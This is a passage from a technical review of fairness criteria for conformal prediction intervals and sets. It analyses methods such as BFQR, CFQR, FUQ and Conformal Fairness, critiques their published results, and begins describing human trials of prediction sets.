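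Equal coverage within each outcome range also doesn't guarantee equal miss rates overall, because poorly covered outcomes may be more common in one group. On the health data, where BFQR had an average gap of 4 points within outcome bins, its overall coverage was 92.7% for white people and 88.5% for others.

A floor sets a minimum coverage level for a chosen bin, and the search skips any exchange that would take the bin below it. The starting levels must also meet the floor, so the builder first raises the bin if necessary and takes the same amount of coverage from other bins. With ten equal bins and a 90% target, raising the lowest bin from 60% to 90% allows the average of the other nine to fall from 93.3% to 90%.

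The extra width also affects people who are not low earners. In the earlier example, suppose a floor on the lowest bin raises the thresholds there from 12 to 16 for women and from 6 to 11 for men. The woman's lower piece grows from [18, 20) to [14, 20), and the man gains a new piece, [19, 20). The builder can run the search with and without the floor to see how much width the floor adds, then weigh that against the harm of missing low earners.

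If the builder adds the linear constraint that two groups have equal overall coverage, the search can start from the same coverage level in every bin. An exchange between two bins will usually break the constraint, so each exchange has to involve at least three. Suppose 50% of women have low salaries, 30% middle and 20% high, while the shares for men are 30%, 40% and 30%. Coverage can then fall by 9 percentage points in the middle bin if it rises by 11 in the high bin and 1 in the low bin. Women's overall coverage changes by 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 11 = 0, and men's by 0.3 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 + 0.3 × 11 = 0.

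### Bins of unequal size

Equal bins are sometimes impossible. In the conflict data that Randahl and colleagues used, 86.7% of the country-months had no deaths, so a single value fills most of the distribution. Each level must then count in proportion to its bin's share of the population, w<sub>m</sub>:

w<sub>1</sub>β<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>M</sub>β<sub>M</sub> = 1 − α.

In their results, standard conformal prediction covered 98% of the zeros and only 52% of the other outcomes. The formula's weighted average is 0.867 × 98% + 0.133 × 52% = 92%, which matches the overall coverage they report. The unweighted average would be 75%. With separate thresholds for zeros and non-zeros, coverage was 90% for both.

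A method can miss its target if it doesn't weight each bin's level by the share of people in that bin. If one bin contains 80% of people and has a level of 85%, and another contains 20% and has a level of 95%, the unweighted average is 90%, but marginal coverage is only guaranteed to be at least 87%.

For unequal bins, Wang and colleagues state a constraint that divides each level by the number of people in the bin. This must be an error, because with hundreds of people per bin the sum could never come near 0.9. Their proof of marginal coverage instead multiplies each level by the probability of its bin, which gives the weighted formula above.

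Exchanges of coverage between bins need the same weights, because lowering coverage by one percentage point in a bin with 20% of the people offsets a rise of only a quarter of a point in a bin with 80%. The search should therefore compare the change in interval width per person covered.

### Choosing levels and thresholds on the same data

BFQR uses one calibration set both to choose the levels and to compute the thresholds. The proof of the cell guarantee doesn't apply here, because it requires β to be fixed before anyone looks at the scores. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla illustrate the general problem with an analyst who starts with 95% prediction sets, finds that most of them contain every label, and switches to 80%. The usual guarantee doesn't apply to the new level, because the analyst chose it after seeing the results.

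Searching for narrow intervals tends to push coverage in one direction because the search exploits chance features of the calibration scores. For example, two equal bins might both have a correct threshold for 90% coverage, with a true change of $500 in the threshold for each percentage point of coverage.

- In the first bin, several scores happen to lie close together just above the threshold. Raising the level to 92% seems to need only $400 more, so the search raises it. The true coverage rises by only 0.8 points, to 90.8%.
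- In the second bin, there happens to be a wide gap just below the threshold. Lowering the level to 88% seems to save $2,000, so the search lowers it. The true coverage falls by 4 points, to 86%.

The levels still average 90%, but the true coverage rates average 88.4%. Groups may also lose different amounts of coverage, because the scores in a small cell are more irregular.

Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction*, measured how bad the loss can be in a related problem, where an analyst builds intervals from K different models and keeps the narrowest. With n calibration people, coverage can fall below the target by at most about

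(√(log(2K)/2) + 1/3)/√n.

For ten models, the bound is about 5 percentage points with 1,000 people and 1.6 points with 10,000. These are worst cases for marginal coverage, and the bound doesn't apply directly to bin levels.

In practice, the loss of coverage may be small, although the guarantee for BFQR still doesn't hold. BFQR's marginal coverage was at or above 90% on all three of Wang and colleagues' datasets. However, rounding k up in every cell raises coverage by about half a percentage point when cells have 100 people, which could hide a loss of similar size. *SpeedCP* (2025), which presents a different conformal method, compares using the full calibration set for both tuning and calibration with using half for each. Both approaches gave similar coverage and prediction set sizes, though using the full set gave slightly too much coverage.

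The reliable remedy is to split the calibration set, choose the levels on one part and compute the thresholds on the other. Given the first part, the levels are constants, so the proof for each cell applies without change. Yang and Kuchibhotla prove the corresponding result for choosing between models.

Splitting the calibration data leaves fewer people per cell. Most of the data should go to the thresholds, because noisy thresholds make coverage unequal, while poorly chosen levels only make the intervals somewhat wider than necessary. With 8,000 calibration people and 40 cells, using 2,000 people to choose the levels leaves an average of 150 per cell instead of 200, and the random gap between groups grows by about 15%. An even split would leave 100 per cell and increase the gap by about 41%. The levels could also come from last year's data, because the cell guarantee holds for any levels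 that don't depend on the current scores.

Methods that avoid a split are less suitable here. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla construct thresholds that are valid for all levels at once, so an analyst can choose any level, but the safety margin is large. For a cell of 500 people and 90% confidence, their simplest version adds about 5.5 percentage points to the level. To hold in 40 cells at once, it would have to add about 8 points, so a level of 90% would need the threshold for 98%. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, avoid most of this extra margin by including the new person in the selection step, and Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, rely on stable selection rules. Both methods select among complete models or prediction sets, so a builder would have to adapt them to bin levels and prove separately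 that coverage holds in every cell.

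## Judging the published results for regression

Most of the evidence for BFQR comes from the experiments that Wang and colleagues presented together with the criterion at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. They used three datasets:

- simulated data on 100,000 people in three groups, numbered 0, 1 and 2, which make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the population (the features help to predict the outcome in groups 0 and 2 but not in group 1)
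- the *Adult* data, with salary as the outcome and sex as the sensitive attribute
- the survey of health-service use, with race as the sensitive attribute.

They ran each experiment on 100 random splits, with three fifths of the people in the training set and one fifth each in the calibration and test sets. The coverage target was 90%. They compared BFQR with five other methods, all based on quantile regression:

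- Pooled calibration (CQR in their tables) applies one threshold to everyone.
- Calibration by group (GCQR) sets one threshold per group and aims at equalized coverage.
- MVP, short for MultiValid Predictor, also aims at the target in every group. It needs no calibration set, so its model trains on that data too.
- CFQR aims at demographic parity, meaning that the ends of the intervals have the same distribution in every group.
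- Calibration by outcome bin (LCQR) aims at 90% coverage in every bin, with the groups pooled.

In the table, "gap" is the mean maximum coverage gap over 20 outcome bins, in percentage points, and BFQR is the version with disjoint pieces.

| Data | Method | Gap | T | Average width | Coverage by group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Pooled | 20.11 | 306.3 | 16.02 | 82.8 / 90.0 / 91.0 |
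| (groups 0 / 1 / 2) | By group | 14.48 | 386.8 | 16.21 | 90.1 / 89.9 / 90.0 |
| | MVP | 9.03 | 71.3 | 16.31 | 89.4 / 90.1 / 90.0 |
| | CFQR | 0.19 | 0.1 | 17.00 | 93.9 / 71.4 / 94.7 |
| | By outcome bin | 6.38 | 18.6 | 17.32 | 91.4 / 90.6 / 90.2 |
| | BFQR | 3.82 | 3.7 | 15.96 | 92.0 / 89.1 / 90.0 |
| *Adult* | Pooled | 5.01 | 67.3 | $93,951 | 90.0 / 89.9 |
| (men / women) | By group | 4.97 | 67.3 | $93,994 | 90.0 / 90.0 |
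| | MVP | 5.50 | 211.0 | $98,230 | 90.1 / 90.1 |
| | CFQR | 3.57 | 18.2 | $147,253 | 90.0 / 90.1 |
| | By outcome bin | 3.91 | 5.0 | $160,108 | 90.5 / 90.5 |
| | BFQR | 3.05 | 3.6 | $91,970 | 91.0 / 89.6 |
| Health use | Pooled | 6.47 | 7.6 | 32.06 | 89.8 / 89.9 |
| (white / non-white) | By group | 6.54 | 9.5 | 32.08 | 89.9 / 89.9 |
| | MVP | 8.27 | 8.8 | 41.08 | 91.0 / 90.8 |
| | CFQR | 0.94 | 0.3 | 36.55 | 87.9 / 93.2 |
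| | By outcome bin | 5.29 | 3.3 | 160.65 | 91.6 / 92.6 |
| | BFQR | 3.99 | 2.3 | 23.11 | 92.7 / 88.5 |

### Smaller gaps without wider intervals

On the *Adult* data, BFQR's gap was 39% smaller than pooled calibration's (3.05 against 5.01 points), and its intervals were 2% narrower. The true reduction in the gap is probably larger, because sampling noise inflates both methods' gaps. T, which corrects for this noise, fell by 95%. Since T squares the gaps, this corresponds to gaps roughly 77% smaller.

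Calibration by outcome bin reduced the gap to 3.91 points and T to 5.0, even though it ignores sex. Calibration by sex alone left T at 67.3. So most of the violation on these data disappeared once the intervals covered every salary range equally well. This may be partly because a difference in errors between the sexes affects coverage less when coverage is high. If one threshold covers 65% of men and 55% of women, and their errors are normally distributed around zero, raising the threshold until average coverage reaches 90% shrinks the gap from 10 points to about 7.

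The intervals were 70% wider than with pooled calibration, presumably because covering 90% of the highest earners requires a threshold so large that many other people's intervals extend into the top bin. Their width also varied more across splits, with a standard deviation of about $8,900, compared with $1,000 for BFQR.

Unlike calibration by outcome bin, BFQR uses thresholds that depend on the group and coverage levels that vary between bins. The experiments don't separate the effects of these two differences, because Wang and colleagues didn't include a version with a threshold for each cell and 90% coverage in every bin. BFQR's intervals are probably narrower because of the varying levels, since thresholds for each group don't avoid the extra width needed to cover the top bin.

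### How the gaps compare with chance

If coverage were 90% in every cell and the groups were spread evenly over the bins, noise in the test set alone would produce an average gap of about 3.7 points on the simulated data and 3.9 on the health data. BFQR's gaps of 3.82 and 3.99 points are close to these values, so they are not evidence of a remaining violation.

For the *Adult* data, Wang and colleagues don't state the number of people. Under pooled calibration, coverage varied between splits with a standard deviation of 0.29 points, which fits a test set of about 21,000. Noise in a test set of that size would produce a gap of about 1.5 points, so it can't explain all of BFQR's 3.05-point gap. BFQR's thresholds are also noisy, because each depends on the calibration scores in a single cell. Together, the two sources of noise would produce a gap of about 2.1 points at 90% coverage, and more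 in bins with lower coverage.

The same calculation for the other two datasets gives 5.2 and 5.5 points, more than BFQR's actual gaps, probably because BFQR's coverage varies a great deal between bins. Noise is largest at 50% coverage and zero at 0% and 100%, so a method that covers some bins almost completely and others poorly will have a smaller mean gap than one that covers 90% everywhere.

The tables don't report BFQR's coverage by outcome bin, so they don't show how low it falls for the poorest people or the heaviest users of health services.

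Two rows for the health data are also inconsistent. Marginal coverage has to lie between the coverage rates of the two groups, but for MVP it is 89.95%, below both groups' rates of 90.97% and 90.75%. The rows for BFQR and calibration by outcome bin imply that about 61% of the people are white. With that share, CFQR's group rates give marginal coverage of 90.0%, but the table lists 90.9%. These errors don't affect the comparison between BFQR and pooled calibration.

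### Why CFQR has the smallest gap

On the simulated data, CFQR has a gap of only 0.19 points, although it covers just 71% of group 1. It also has the smallest gap on the health data. These small gaps are surprising because the method does not condition on the true outcome. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022) designed it, under the name CFQP, in *Conformalized Fairness via Quantile Regression* to remove differences between groups in the predictions themselves. The method has four steps.

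1. Fit a quantile regression model, which gives each person a lower and an upper end.
2. Find the rank of the person's upper end within their own group.
3. Look up the upper end at that rank in every group, and replace the person's upper end with the average of these values, weighted by group size. Do the same for the lower end.
4. Calibrate the new intervals with one pooled threshold.

Suppose a population is half women and half men, and the upper end of one woman's prediction interval is $80,000, higher than that of 70% of women. If the man at the same rank among men has an upper end of $100,000, the adjustment gives both of them the average, $90,000. Doing this at every rank gives the upper ends the same distribution for both sexes.

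CFQR's tiny gap probably arose because it gave nearly everyone in the simulation the same interval, and a constant interval satisfies EOC. If the features predict little, the original intervals differ mainly between groups, and averaging across groups removes that difference.

The size of the gap supports this explanation. Each bin has about 1,000 people from the test set, and if coverage were 90% in every bin, noise alone would produce a gap twenty times as large as 0.19 points. With an average gap this small, hardly any bins can be partly covered. Since the intervals miss a tenth of the population, they must miss almost everyone in about two of the twenty bins and cover almost everyone in the other eighteen. A constant interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile of outcomes would do this, because its ends would coincide with the edges of the outermost bins. Its expected gap is about 0.2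 points, allowing for chance differences between the calibration and test sets.

Group 1's low coverage would then mean that its outcomes are often extreme. The group is 20% of the population but would have to make up 57% of the people in the two missed bins.

This is an inference from averages, and the other evidence is mixed:

- CFQR's intervals are only 6% wider than those of pooled calibration on the simulated data, which is plausible if the features carry little information.
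- The health data show a similar pattern, with a gap of 0.94 points where noise at 90% coverage would give 3.9.
- The *Adult* data don't. CFQR's gap there is 3.57 points, more than noise would produce, so a constant interval can't be the explanation.
- The formula that Wang and colleagues print for the simulated data makes group 1's outcomes less extreme than the others', which would contradict the explanation. However, it can't be the formula they used. With it, intervals that cover 90% of any group would have to be more than 30 wide on average, about twice the widths in their table.

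Running their public code and plotting CFQR's intervals would settle the matter.

There is also reason for some caution about CFQR's poor results for width. On the *Adult* data, its intervals were 57% wider than those of pooled calibration. But when Liu and colleagues tested the method on US government salaries, with race as the sensitive attribute, the adjustment changed the average width by less than 2%, for example from 0.61 to 0.62 with random forests. On the health data, CFQR widened intervals by 14% in Wang and colleagues' experiments but by at most about 3% in the original paper. Liu and colleagues did find a large increase on crime data, where the groups' predictions differed most. Differences in the base models and the scale of the outcome may account for some of the disagreement, but neither paper explains it.

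### The depression study and its definition of EOC

Li and Zhou (2025), in *Fair Uncertainty Quantification for Depression Prediction*, applied what they call EOC to models that predict a person's score on a depression questionnaire from video or speech. They adapted BFQR into a method called FUQ and reported smaller coverage gaps than BFQR on every dataset. But their definition is

P(V = 1 | A = 0) = P(V = 1 | A = 1) ≥ 1 − α,

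which doesn't condition on the true outcome Y. This is equalized coverage.

The optimization constraint has the same problem. FUQ uses outcome bins, as BFQR does, but it gives each group its own coverage level β<sub>m,a</sub> in bin m and requires only that the levels average to the target within each group:

(β<sub>1,a</sub> + … + β<sub>M,a</sub>)/M = 1 − α for every group a.

Suppose there are two bins, for mild and severe depression, with levels of 98% and 82% for women and 82% and 98% for men. Both groups average 90%, so the constraint holds, but the intervals miss 18% of severely depressed women and 2% of severely depressed men. BFQR prevents this by using the same level for every group in a bin.

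FUQ's search can even create such differences. It lowers the threshold of the better-covered group in the bin where this reduces width the most, and raises the threshold of the other group in the bin where this adds the least width. These may be different bins, so the overall gap can close while the gap within a bin grows.

The constraint doesn't guarantee equalized coverage either, because it weights every bin equally even if most of a group's members are in one bin. If 70% of the women are in the mild bin, their overall coverage is 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 82% = 93.2%, not 90%.

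The fairness measure in the results is the percentage-point difference in overall coverage between the groups. The table shows it for FUQ, BFQR and pooled calibration of a quantile model.

| Dataset and attribute | Gap in overall coverage, FUQ / BFQR / pooled | Average width, FUQ / BFQR / pooled |
|---|---|---|
| AVEC 2013 (video), sex | 0.38 / 1.79 / 0.98 | 22.68 / 24.48 / 26.70 |
| AVEC 2014 (video), sex | 0.48 / 1.00 / 1.15 | 19.77 / 19.15 / 22.41 |
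| DAIC-WOZ (speech), sex | 0.48 / 2.77 / 2.23 | 19.77 / 22.01 / 19.52 |
| MODMA (speech), sex | 0.22 / 0.60 / 0.33 | 19.92 / 21.19 / 19.63 |
| MODMA (speech), age | 0.72 / 1.92 / 2.47 | 18.55 / 20.27 / 19.99 |

Li and Zhou conclude that BFQR fails to correct the imbalance between groups. But BFQR isn't designed to equalize overall coverage, so these results don't measure how well it achieves EOC.

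The study is also weak evidence about equalized coverage, because its test sets are tiny: 50 videos for each AVEC dataset, 47 people for DAIC-WOZ and about ten for MODMA. AVEC 2014 has 32 women's and 18 men's videos, so if each video counted once, men's coverage could change only in steps of 5.6 points. The reported rates are finer than that, so they must count the short clips into which Li and Zhou cut each video, or average several runs. Clips from one video share a single depression score, so a thousand clips contain far less information than a thousand people. If the intervals cover either all of a video's clips or none, chance would produce an average gap of about 7 points between men's and women's coverage. Differences of one or two points between methods therefore mean little, and splitting 18 men into outcome bins would leave too few videos in each bin to audit EOC.

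Some of the figures are also inconsistent. In 8 of the 16 rows for the rival methods in the comparison by sex, overall coverage doesn't fall between the rates for women and men. BFQR on MODMA, for example, has 98.2% overall but 95.4% for women and 96.0% for men. Li and Zhou may have trained separate models for women, for men and for everyone. The prediction errors are consistent with this, since the mean absolute error on MODMA is 5.64 overall but 7.84 for women and 5.87 for men. If so, the coverage gap between women and men is a difference between two models and doesn't measure how coverage would differ between the sexes under one model.

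The intervals are also too wide to help a clinician much. The questionnaire behind the DAIC-WOZ scores is scored from 0 to 24, and FUQ's intervals have an average width of 19.77, more than four fifths of that scale.

### How to check what a paper measures

A paper may cite Wang and colleagues for its definition and still measure something else, so the name alone is not enough. To find out whether a paper measures EOC or equalized coverage, a reader can look in three places:

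- The definition should compare groups at a fixed outcome, so Y = y or an outcome bin must appear after the vertical bar, next to A = a.
- The method should tie the groups' coverage together within each bin. A constraint on each group's average over the bins is not enough.
- The results should compute the gap between groups in each bin first and average afterwards. A table with only one coverage rate per group can't show whether EOC holds.

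Outcome bins in the algorithm don't settle the question, as FUQ shows.

### Few newer regression results

Regression studies from 2025 and 2026 that report coverage gaps between groups within outcome bins are very hard to find, and there seems to be no independent replication of the BFQR results. Recent work on fair intervals mostly compares coverage between whole groups. *Accelerometry-Derived Digital Biomarkers for Cardiometabolic Risk* (2026) examines coverage by sex and by five categories of race and ethnicity, using intervals of constant width. *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration* (2025) predicts how long power repairs will take after a disaster. It calibrates by group to narrow the coverage gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups, which slightly lowers coverage for the advantaged groups.

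*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audits predictions about Alzheimer's disease for finer groups, including combinations of diagnosis and variants of APOE, a gene linked to the risk of the disease. Its calibration method matched the coverage of a more elaborate conditional method, and its intervals were up to about 35% narrower for the clinical subgroups. Such an audit can find patients whom a comparison by sex or race would overlook, but it does not replace comparing people with the same true outcome.

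Randahl and colleagues' study of conflict deaths has the opposite limitation. Toccaceli describes its aim as equity across "label subgroups", meaning ranges of the outcome, but the study doesn't compare sensitive groups within those ranges.

*Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) offers a framework that could combine the two. It is designed to reach the target coverage at every value of a chosen variable, which may depend on both the features and the outcome. If that variable recorded both a person's group and their outcome bin, the method would target 90% coverage for every combination of group and bin. The paper's fairness example uses only the sensitive attribute, which again gives equalized coverage.

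## Prediction sets for classification when the group is unknown

BFQR requires a new person's group, which a lender may not know or may not be legally allowed to use. Vadlamani and colleagues' Conformal Fairness framework handles this case for classification. It uses group membership in the calibration data but applies the same thresholds to every new person, so two applicants with identical features get the same prediction set regardless of sex. As a result, coverage is no longer exactly equal across groups, but the framework is designed to keep the coverage gap between them within a tolerance c at labels the builder chooses.

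### How the search works

In classification, the conformity score is often one minus the model's probability for a label, and the prediction set contains every label whose score is at most the threshold. Computing the sex-blind threshold for one label, such as "high income", takes six steps.

1. Compute the ordinary threshold for the marginal coverage target, say 90%. The search starts there and only moves up.
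2. In the calibration set, pick out the people in each group whose true label is "high income". Each group's high earners form one cell.
3. At a candidate threshold, count how many of the n people in each cell have a score at or below it. Call this number k.
4. Add a margin for the finite sample, by taking coverage in the cell to lie between k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/(n + 1).
5. Subtract the lowest lower bound of any group from the highest upper bound.
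6. Keep the smallest threshold at which this worst gap is at most c.

Ordinary calibration finds the threshold that gives a chosen coverage level, whereas step 3 takes a threshold and finds the coverage it gives. The search can succeed because coverage in every group approaches 100% as the threshold rises. But the gap between groups may widen before it closes. A small increase in the threshold could raise coverage from 92% to 97% for men and only from 88% to 90% for women, widening the gap from 4 to 7 percentage points, so each candidate threshold has to be checked separately.

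The search ends at the largest score in the calibration set, where k equals n in every cell and the worst gap is 1/(n + 1), in the smallest cell. A tolerance of 0.05 therefore requires at least 19 people in each cell. If any cell has fewer, no threshold passes, and the builder has to put the label in everyone's set. Vadlamani and colleagues note that a regulator may set c instead of the builder.

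### A worked example

Suppose the calibration set contains 200 men and 200 women with high incomes, and c is 0.05. The counts are invented.

| | Ordinary threshold | Raised threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Men covered | 194 (97%) | 197 (98.5%) |
| Women covered | 176 (88%) | 188 (94%) |
| Upper bound for men | 195/201 = 97.0% | 198/201 = 98.5% |
| Lower bound for women | 176/201 = 87.6% | 188/201 = 93.5% |
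| Worst gap | 9.5 points | 4.98 points |

The raised threshold just passes. If there were only 100 high-earning women and the threshold covered 94 of them, the lower bound would be 94/101, or 93.1%, and the gap of 5.4 points would be too large. The threshold would have to rise to cover at least one more woman.

The higher threshold also adds "high income" to the prediction sets of people who don't have a high income. Suppose a quarter of the population are high earners, half of them women, and the share of lower earners whose sets contain the label rises from 30% to 45%. The average set then grows by 0.12 labels, and more than 90% of this growth comes from wrong labels.

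### Separate thresholds for each label

A builder can search for one threshold for all the chosen labels or a separate threshold for each. A single threshold has to meet the tolerance at the most difficult label, which enlarges the sets for every other label too. With separate thresholds, any label that already meets the tolerance or that the builder hasn't chosen keeps its ordinary threshold.

Vadlamani and colleagues show their equal-opportunity results only in plots, but they give exact set sizes for the four-fifths rule. This rule requires each group's sets to contain a label at least 80% as often as any other group's, regardless of the true label. The table gives the average number of labels per set when each label is scored by adding up the predicted probabilities from the most likely label down to the one being tested.

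| Data | Possible labels | Ordinary sets | Threshold per label | Single threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 4 | 2.21 | 2.67 | 3.56 |
| ACSEducation | 6 | 2.98 | 4.73 | 5.66 |
| Credit | 4 | 2.33 | 2.51 | 2.56 |

On the first two datasets, separate thresholds produced sets with almost one label fewer on average than a single threshold did. In some single-threshold experiments on ACSEducation, every set contained all six labels. This made the coverage gap zero but the predictions worthless, as with the constant interval that satisfies EOC in regression.

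A drawback of separate thresholds is that the gap in new data has more chances to exceed c, because the search stops at the edge of the tolerance for each label it adjusts. With a single threshold, only the most difficult label is close to the limit.

### What knowing the group saves

If the lender knew each applicant's sex, it could leave the men's threshold and sets unchanged and raise the women's threshold until it covered 185 of the 200 high-earning women. The worst gap would be (195 − 185)/201, or 4.98 points, so women's coverage would need to reach only 92.5% rather than 94%. The lender could also aim for the same coverage level in both groups, as BFQR does. A common threshold gives equal coverage only where the same share of each group's scores falls below it. As c shrinks towards zero, the search will usually end with the label in almost everyone's set.

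Srinivasan and colleagues measured how much knowing the group reduces set size on ACSEducation, though for demographic parity rather than equal opportunity. With c = 0.1, thresholds by label gave sets of 5.01 labels on average, and thresholds by label and group gave 4.79. With c = 0.2, the averages were 3.98 and 3.61. Knowing the group made the sets 4% to 9% smaller, but they remained large for a problem with six labels.

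The same researchers did not test equal opportunity on Fitzpatrick, a dataset of skin conditions with skin type as the sensitive attribute. They expected that forcing true-positive rates to match would give a degenerate solution, because some conditions are more common in people with certain skin types. As in the Tay-Sachs example, equal coverage is still possible, but a common threshold high enough to cover the true cases in a low-risk group may put the condition in nearly every patient's set. Using a separate threshold for each skin type would confine most of these extra inclusions to the low-risk group.

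### Whether the guarantee survives the search

The marginal guarantee still holds because the final thresholds are never below the ordinary one, whatever the calibration data look like. The sets can therefore only gain labels, which cannot lower coverage.

The limit on the gap is less secure. Vadlamani and colleagues state their bounds for a threshold fixed in advance, but the search chooses the threshold from the same scores, and they don't correct for this. BFQR's search has the same problem.

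Even for a fixed threshold, the margin is too small to hold in every calibration set. Suppose a threshold covers exactly 90% of high-earning women in the population. Among 200 such women in a calibration set, the number covered, k, has a standard deviation of about 4, or 2 percentage points, but the interval from k/201 to (k + 1)/201 is only half a percentage point wide. It contains 90% only when k is 180, which happens in about 9% of calibration sets. The rank argument behind the bounds applies to a rank chosen beforehand, but the rank of a fixed threshold varies with the data. The bounds are therefore correct only on average over calibration sets.

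In the worked example, the observed gap of 4.5 points has a standard error of 1.9 points, and the margin adds less than half a point. Since the search stops as soon as the observed gap is small enough, the true gap would exceed 5 points in roughly 40% of calibration sets. The share may be higher, because the search can also stop at a threshold where the observed gap dips by chance. Having many groups has the opposite effect, because the largest of many noisy gaps usually overstates the largest true gap, which makes the search more conservative.

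The correction by Sarkar and Kuchibhotla would restore the guarantee, but with two groups of 500 it adds about 12 percentage points to the gap, which alone exceeds the tolerance. With 10,000 people per cell, the total falls to 2.7 points, so a tolerance of 0.05 becomes practical.

A less demanding check is to audit the finished thresholds on separate data. Vadlamani and colleagues propose reusing steps 2 to 5 for this audit, which works even if the auditor can't see inside the model, provided the audit set is exchangeable with the calibration data. The result still needs a standard error or a permutation test.

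### Results for equal opportunity

The experiments started from ordinary prediction sets with a 90% target and tried tolerances of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The calibration and test sets each contained a quarter of the labelled people. The fairness measure was the largest coverage gap between any two groups at any chosen label, which is stricter than the average over bins that Wang and colleagues report.

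ACSIncome holds US census data on about 1.66 million people in nine racial groups, with income divided into four equal brackets. Separate thresholds for each label kept the worst equal-opportunity gap at or below the tolerance for all three conformity scores tested, and the gap was smaller than with ordinary sets. A single threshold controlled the gap better but gave larger sets. These results are the most convincing because the calibration set has about 416,000 people, an average of more than 11,000 for each combination of racial group and income bracket, although the smallest racial groups have far fewer.

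On the Credit dataset of 30,000 people, the model predicted education level. The paper's table of datasets gives age as the sensitive attribute, while its appendix gives gender, so it isn't clear which groups the results compare. The framework met the tolerances with only slightly larger sets. For one of the five scores, which came from a neural network that uses links between similar customers, the ordinary sets already met the tolerance, so the search left them unchanged.

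Pokec-n is part of a Slovak social network, and the model predicted users' field of work. When the groups were men and women, the coverage gaps were already small, and even a tolerance of 0.05 hardly changed the set sizes. When the groups were two regions, the same tolerance required larger sets. On Pokec-z, another part of the network, the gender gap for ordinary sets exceeded several of the tolerances, so sets that are fair in one population may not be fair in a similar one.

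### Small cells when two attributes combine

Vadlamani and colleagues also combined gender and region on Pokec-n, which makes four groups. Combining these with the four labels gives 16 cells, and the calibration set of about 2,200 people has an average of 137 in each. The framework reduced the worst gap, but at c = 0.1 the gap in the test data was slightly above the tolerance. They attribute this to the small cells and maintain that the guarantee still holds.

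The excess is unsurprising because the margin covers little of the noise. In a cell of 137 people, the margin is 0.7 points, while observed coverage near 90% has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Even if true coverage were 90% in all 16 cells, noise in a test set of this size would typically produce a worst gap of 7 to 8 points. A test on Pokec-n therefore can't show whether a tolerance of 0.05 is met at that coverage level.

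The paper cites a suggested size of 1,000 calibration points. If each of the 16 cells needed that many, the calibration set would need 16,000 people, nearly twice the 8,797 labelled people in the whole dataset. A third attribute with two values would double the requirement.

### Data held by several organizations

Pooling data from several hospitals or banks would enlarge the cells, but privacy rules may prevent it. FedCF, a 2025 extension by Srinivasan and colleagues, lets each organization take part without sharing its records. For a candidate threshold, each organization counts the people in each cell whose scores are at or below it and sends the server two numbers per cell. The server combines these numbers into bounds on coverage for the whole federation.

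These bounds are wider than for pooled data. If K clients together have N people in a cell, k of whom the threshold covers, and the server weights clients by the size of their calibration sets, the bounds simplify to

k/(N + K) ≤ coverage ≤ (k + K)/N.

Suppose 48 clients together have 1,000 people in a cell and the threshold covers 900 of them. The bounds are then 85.9% and 94.8%, almost 9 points apart. If the same people were in one calibration set, the bounds would be 0.1 points apart. FedCF can give a threshold below the maximum only if every cell has at least 2K/c people across the federation. With 48 clients and c = 0.05, that is 1,920 people per cell, with no minimum for any single client.

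FedCF also replaces the grid search, because every candidate threshold requires a round of messages. It raises the threshold when the gap is above c, with larger steps when the gap is far above, and lowers it when the gap is below c. Random restarts reduce the risk of stopping too early, since the gap doesn't fall steadily. After enough rounds, the server can work out the distribution of each client's scores, so Srinivasan and colleagues also offer a slower, more private protocol.

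Another version of the method replaces the bounds with point estimates. On ACSEducation split among 48 US states, the bounds kept the gap within the tolerance c but made the sets very large. The point estimates gave smaller sets, and their gaps sometimes exceeded c but were smaller than with ordinary sets. The wide bounds probably succeeded partly because they happened to leave room for the sampling noise that the original margin ignores.

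### Thresholds that depend on a person's features

A person's other features can contain information about their group. A common threshold doesn't use this information, but MOPI, the method in *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization*, can. MOPI conditions coverage on a variable that it uses only during calibration, so this variable can combine sex with the true label even though both are unknown for a new person.

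A builder could apply MOPI to EOC by giving each label its own threshold that varies with the person's features. The argument behind the paper's error bound would use an average of the thresholds that suit women and men, weighted by each sex's share of the people with those features, much as Bairaktari and colleagues do. Each sex has one ideal threshold per label, so the bound depends on how well the features predict sex, not on how well they predict income. This part of the error disappears if the features predict sex perfectly, but if they are unrelated to sex, everyone gets the same compromise threshold for each label.

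In the paper's simulations of equalized coverage with hidden groups, the coverage errors shrank as the features predicted the group better. On data about crime in US communities, with racial composition hidden at prediction time, MOPI's coverage was more balanced than that of three other methods. Nobody appears to have tested MOPI for EOC, and its theory bounds the error only up to unspecified constants, so anyone building a system with it would need a separate audit. A lender should also check whether the law allows thresholds that depend on the probability that an applicant is a woman, since they may amount to using her sex indirectly.

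## Whether equal coverage leads to fair decisions

A prediction set or interval usually affects people through a decision, such as a loan or a diagnosis, and no coverage criterion constrains that decision directly. Cresswell and colleagues object to coverage criteria in general on these grounds. They distinguish procedural fairness, which concerns how a system treats people, from substantive fairness, which concerns how people fare as a result. They argue that coverage "is not an outcome" but a by-product of the way conformal prediction measures uncertainty, so both equalized coverage and EOC are procedural. Equal coverage could still lead to fairer decisions in practice, and they tested whether equalized coverage does.

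### Trials with human decision makers

Cresswell and colleagues published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They recruited 600 paid participants online, 200 for each of three tasks:

- naming a person's occupation from an image that appeared for one second, with 20 options and four age groups (one of them "unknown")
- naming a person's occupation from a short biography, with 10 options and sex as the sensitive attribute
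- naming the emotion in a recording of an actor's voice, with 8 options and the actor's sex as the sensitive attribute.

The groups consist of the people in the images, biographies and recordings, not the participants. In each task, 50 participants worked without help. Another 150, 50 for each method, saw prediction sets with a 90% coverage target. The methods were pooled calibration, calibration by group, and average-k, a non-conformal method that applies one cut-off to the model's predicted probabilities. Everyone answered 50 questions, could choose any label, and saw the correct answer after each question.

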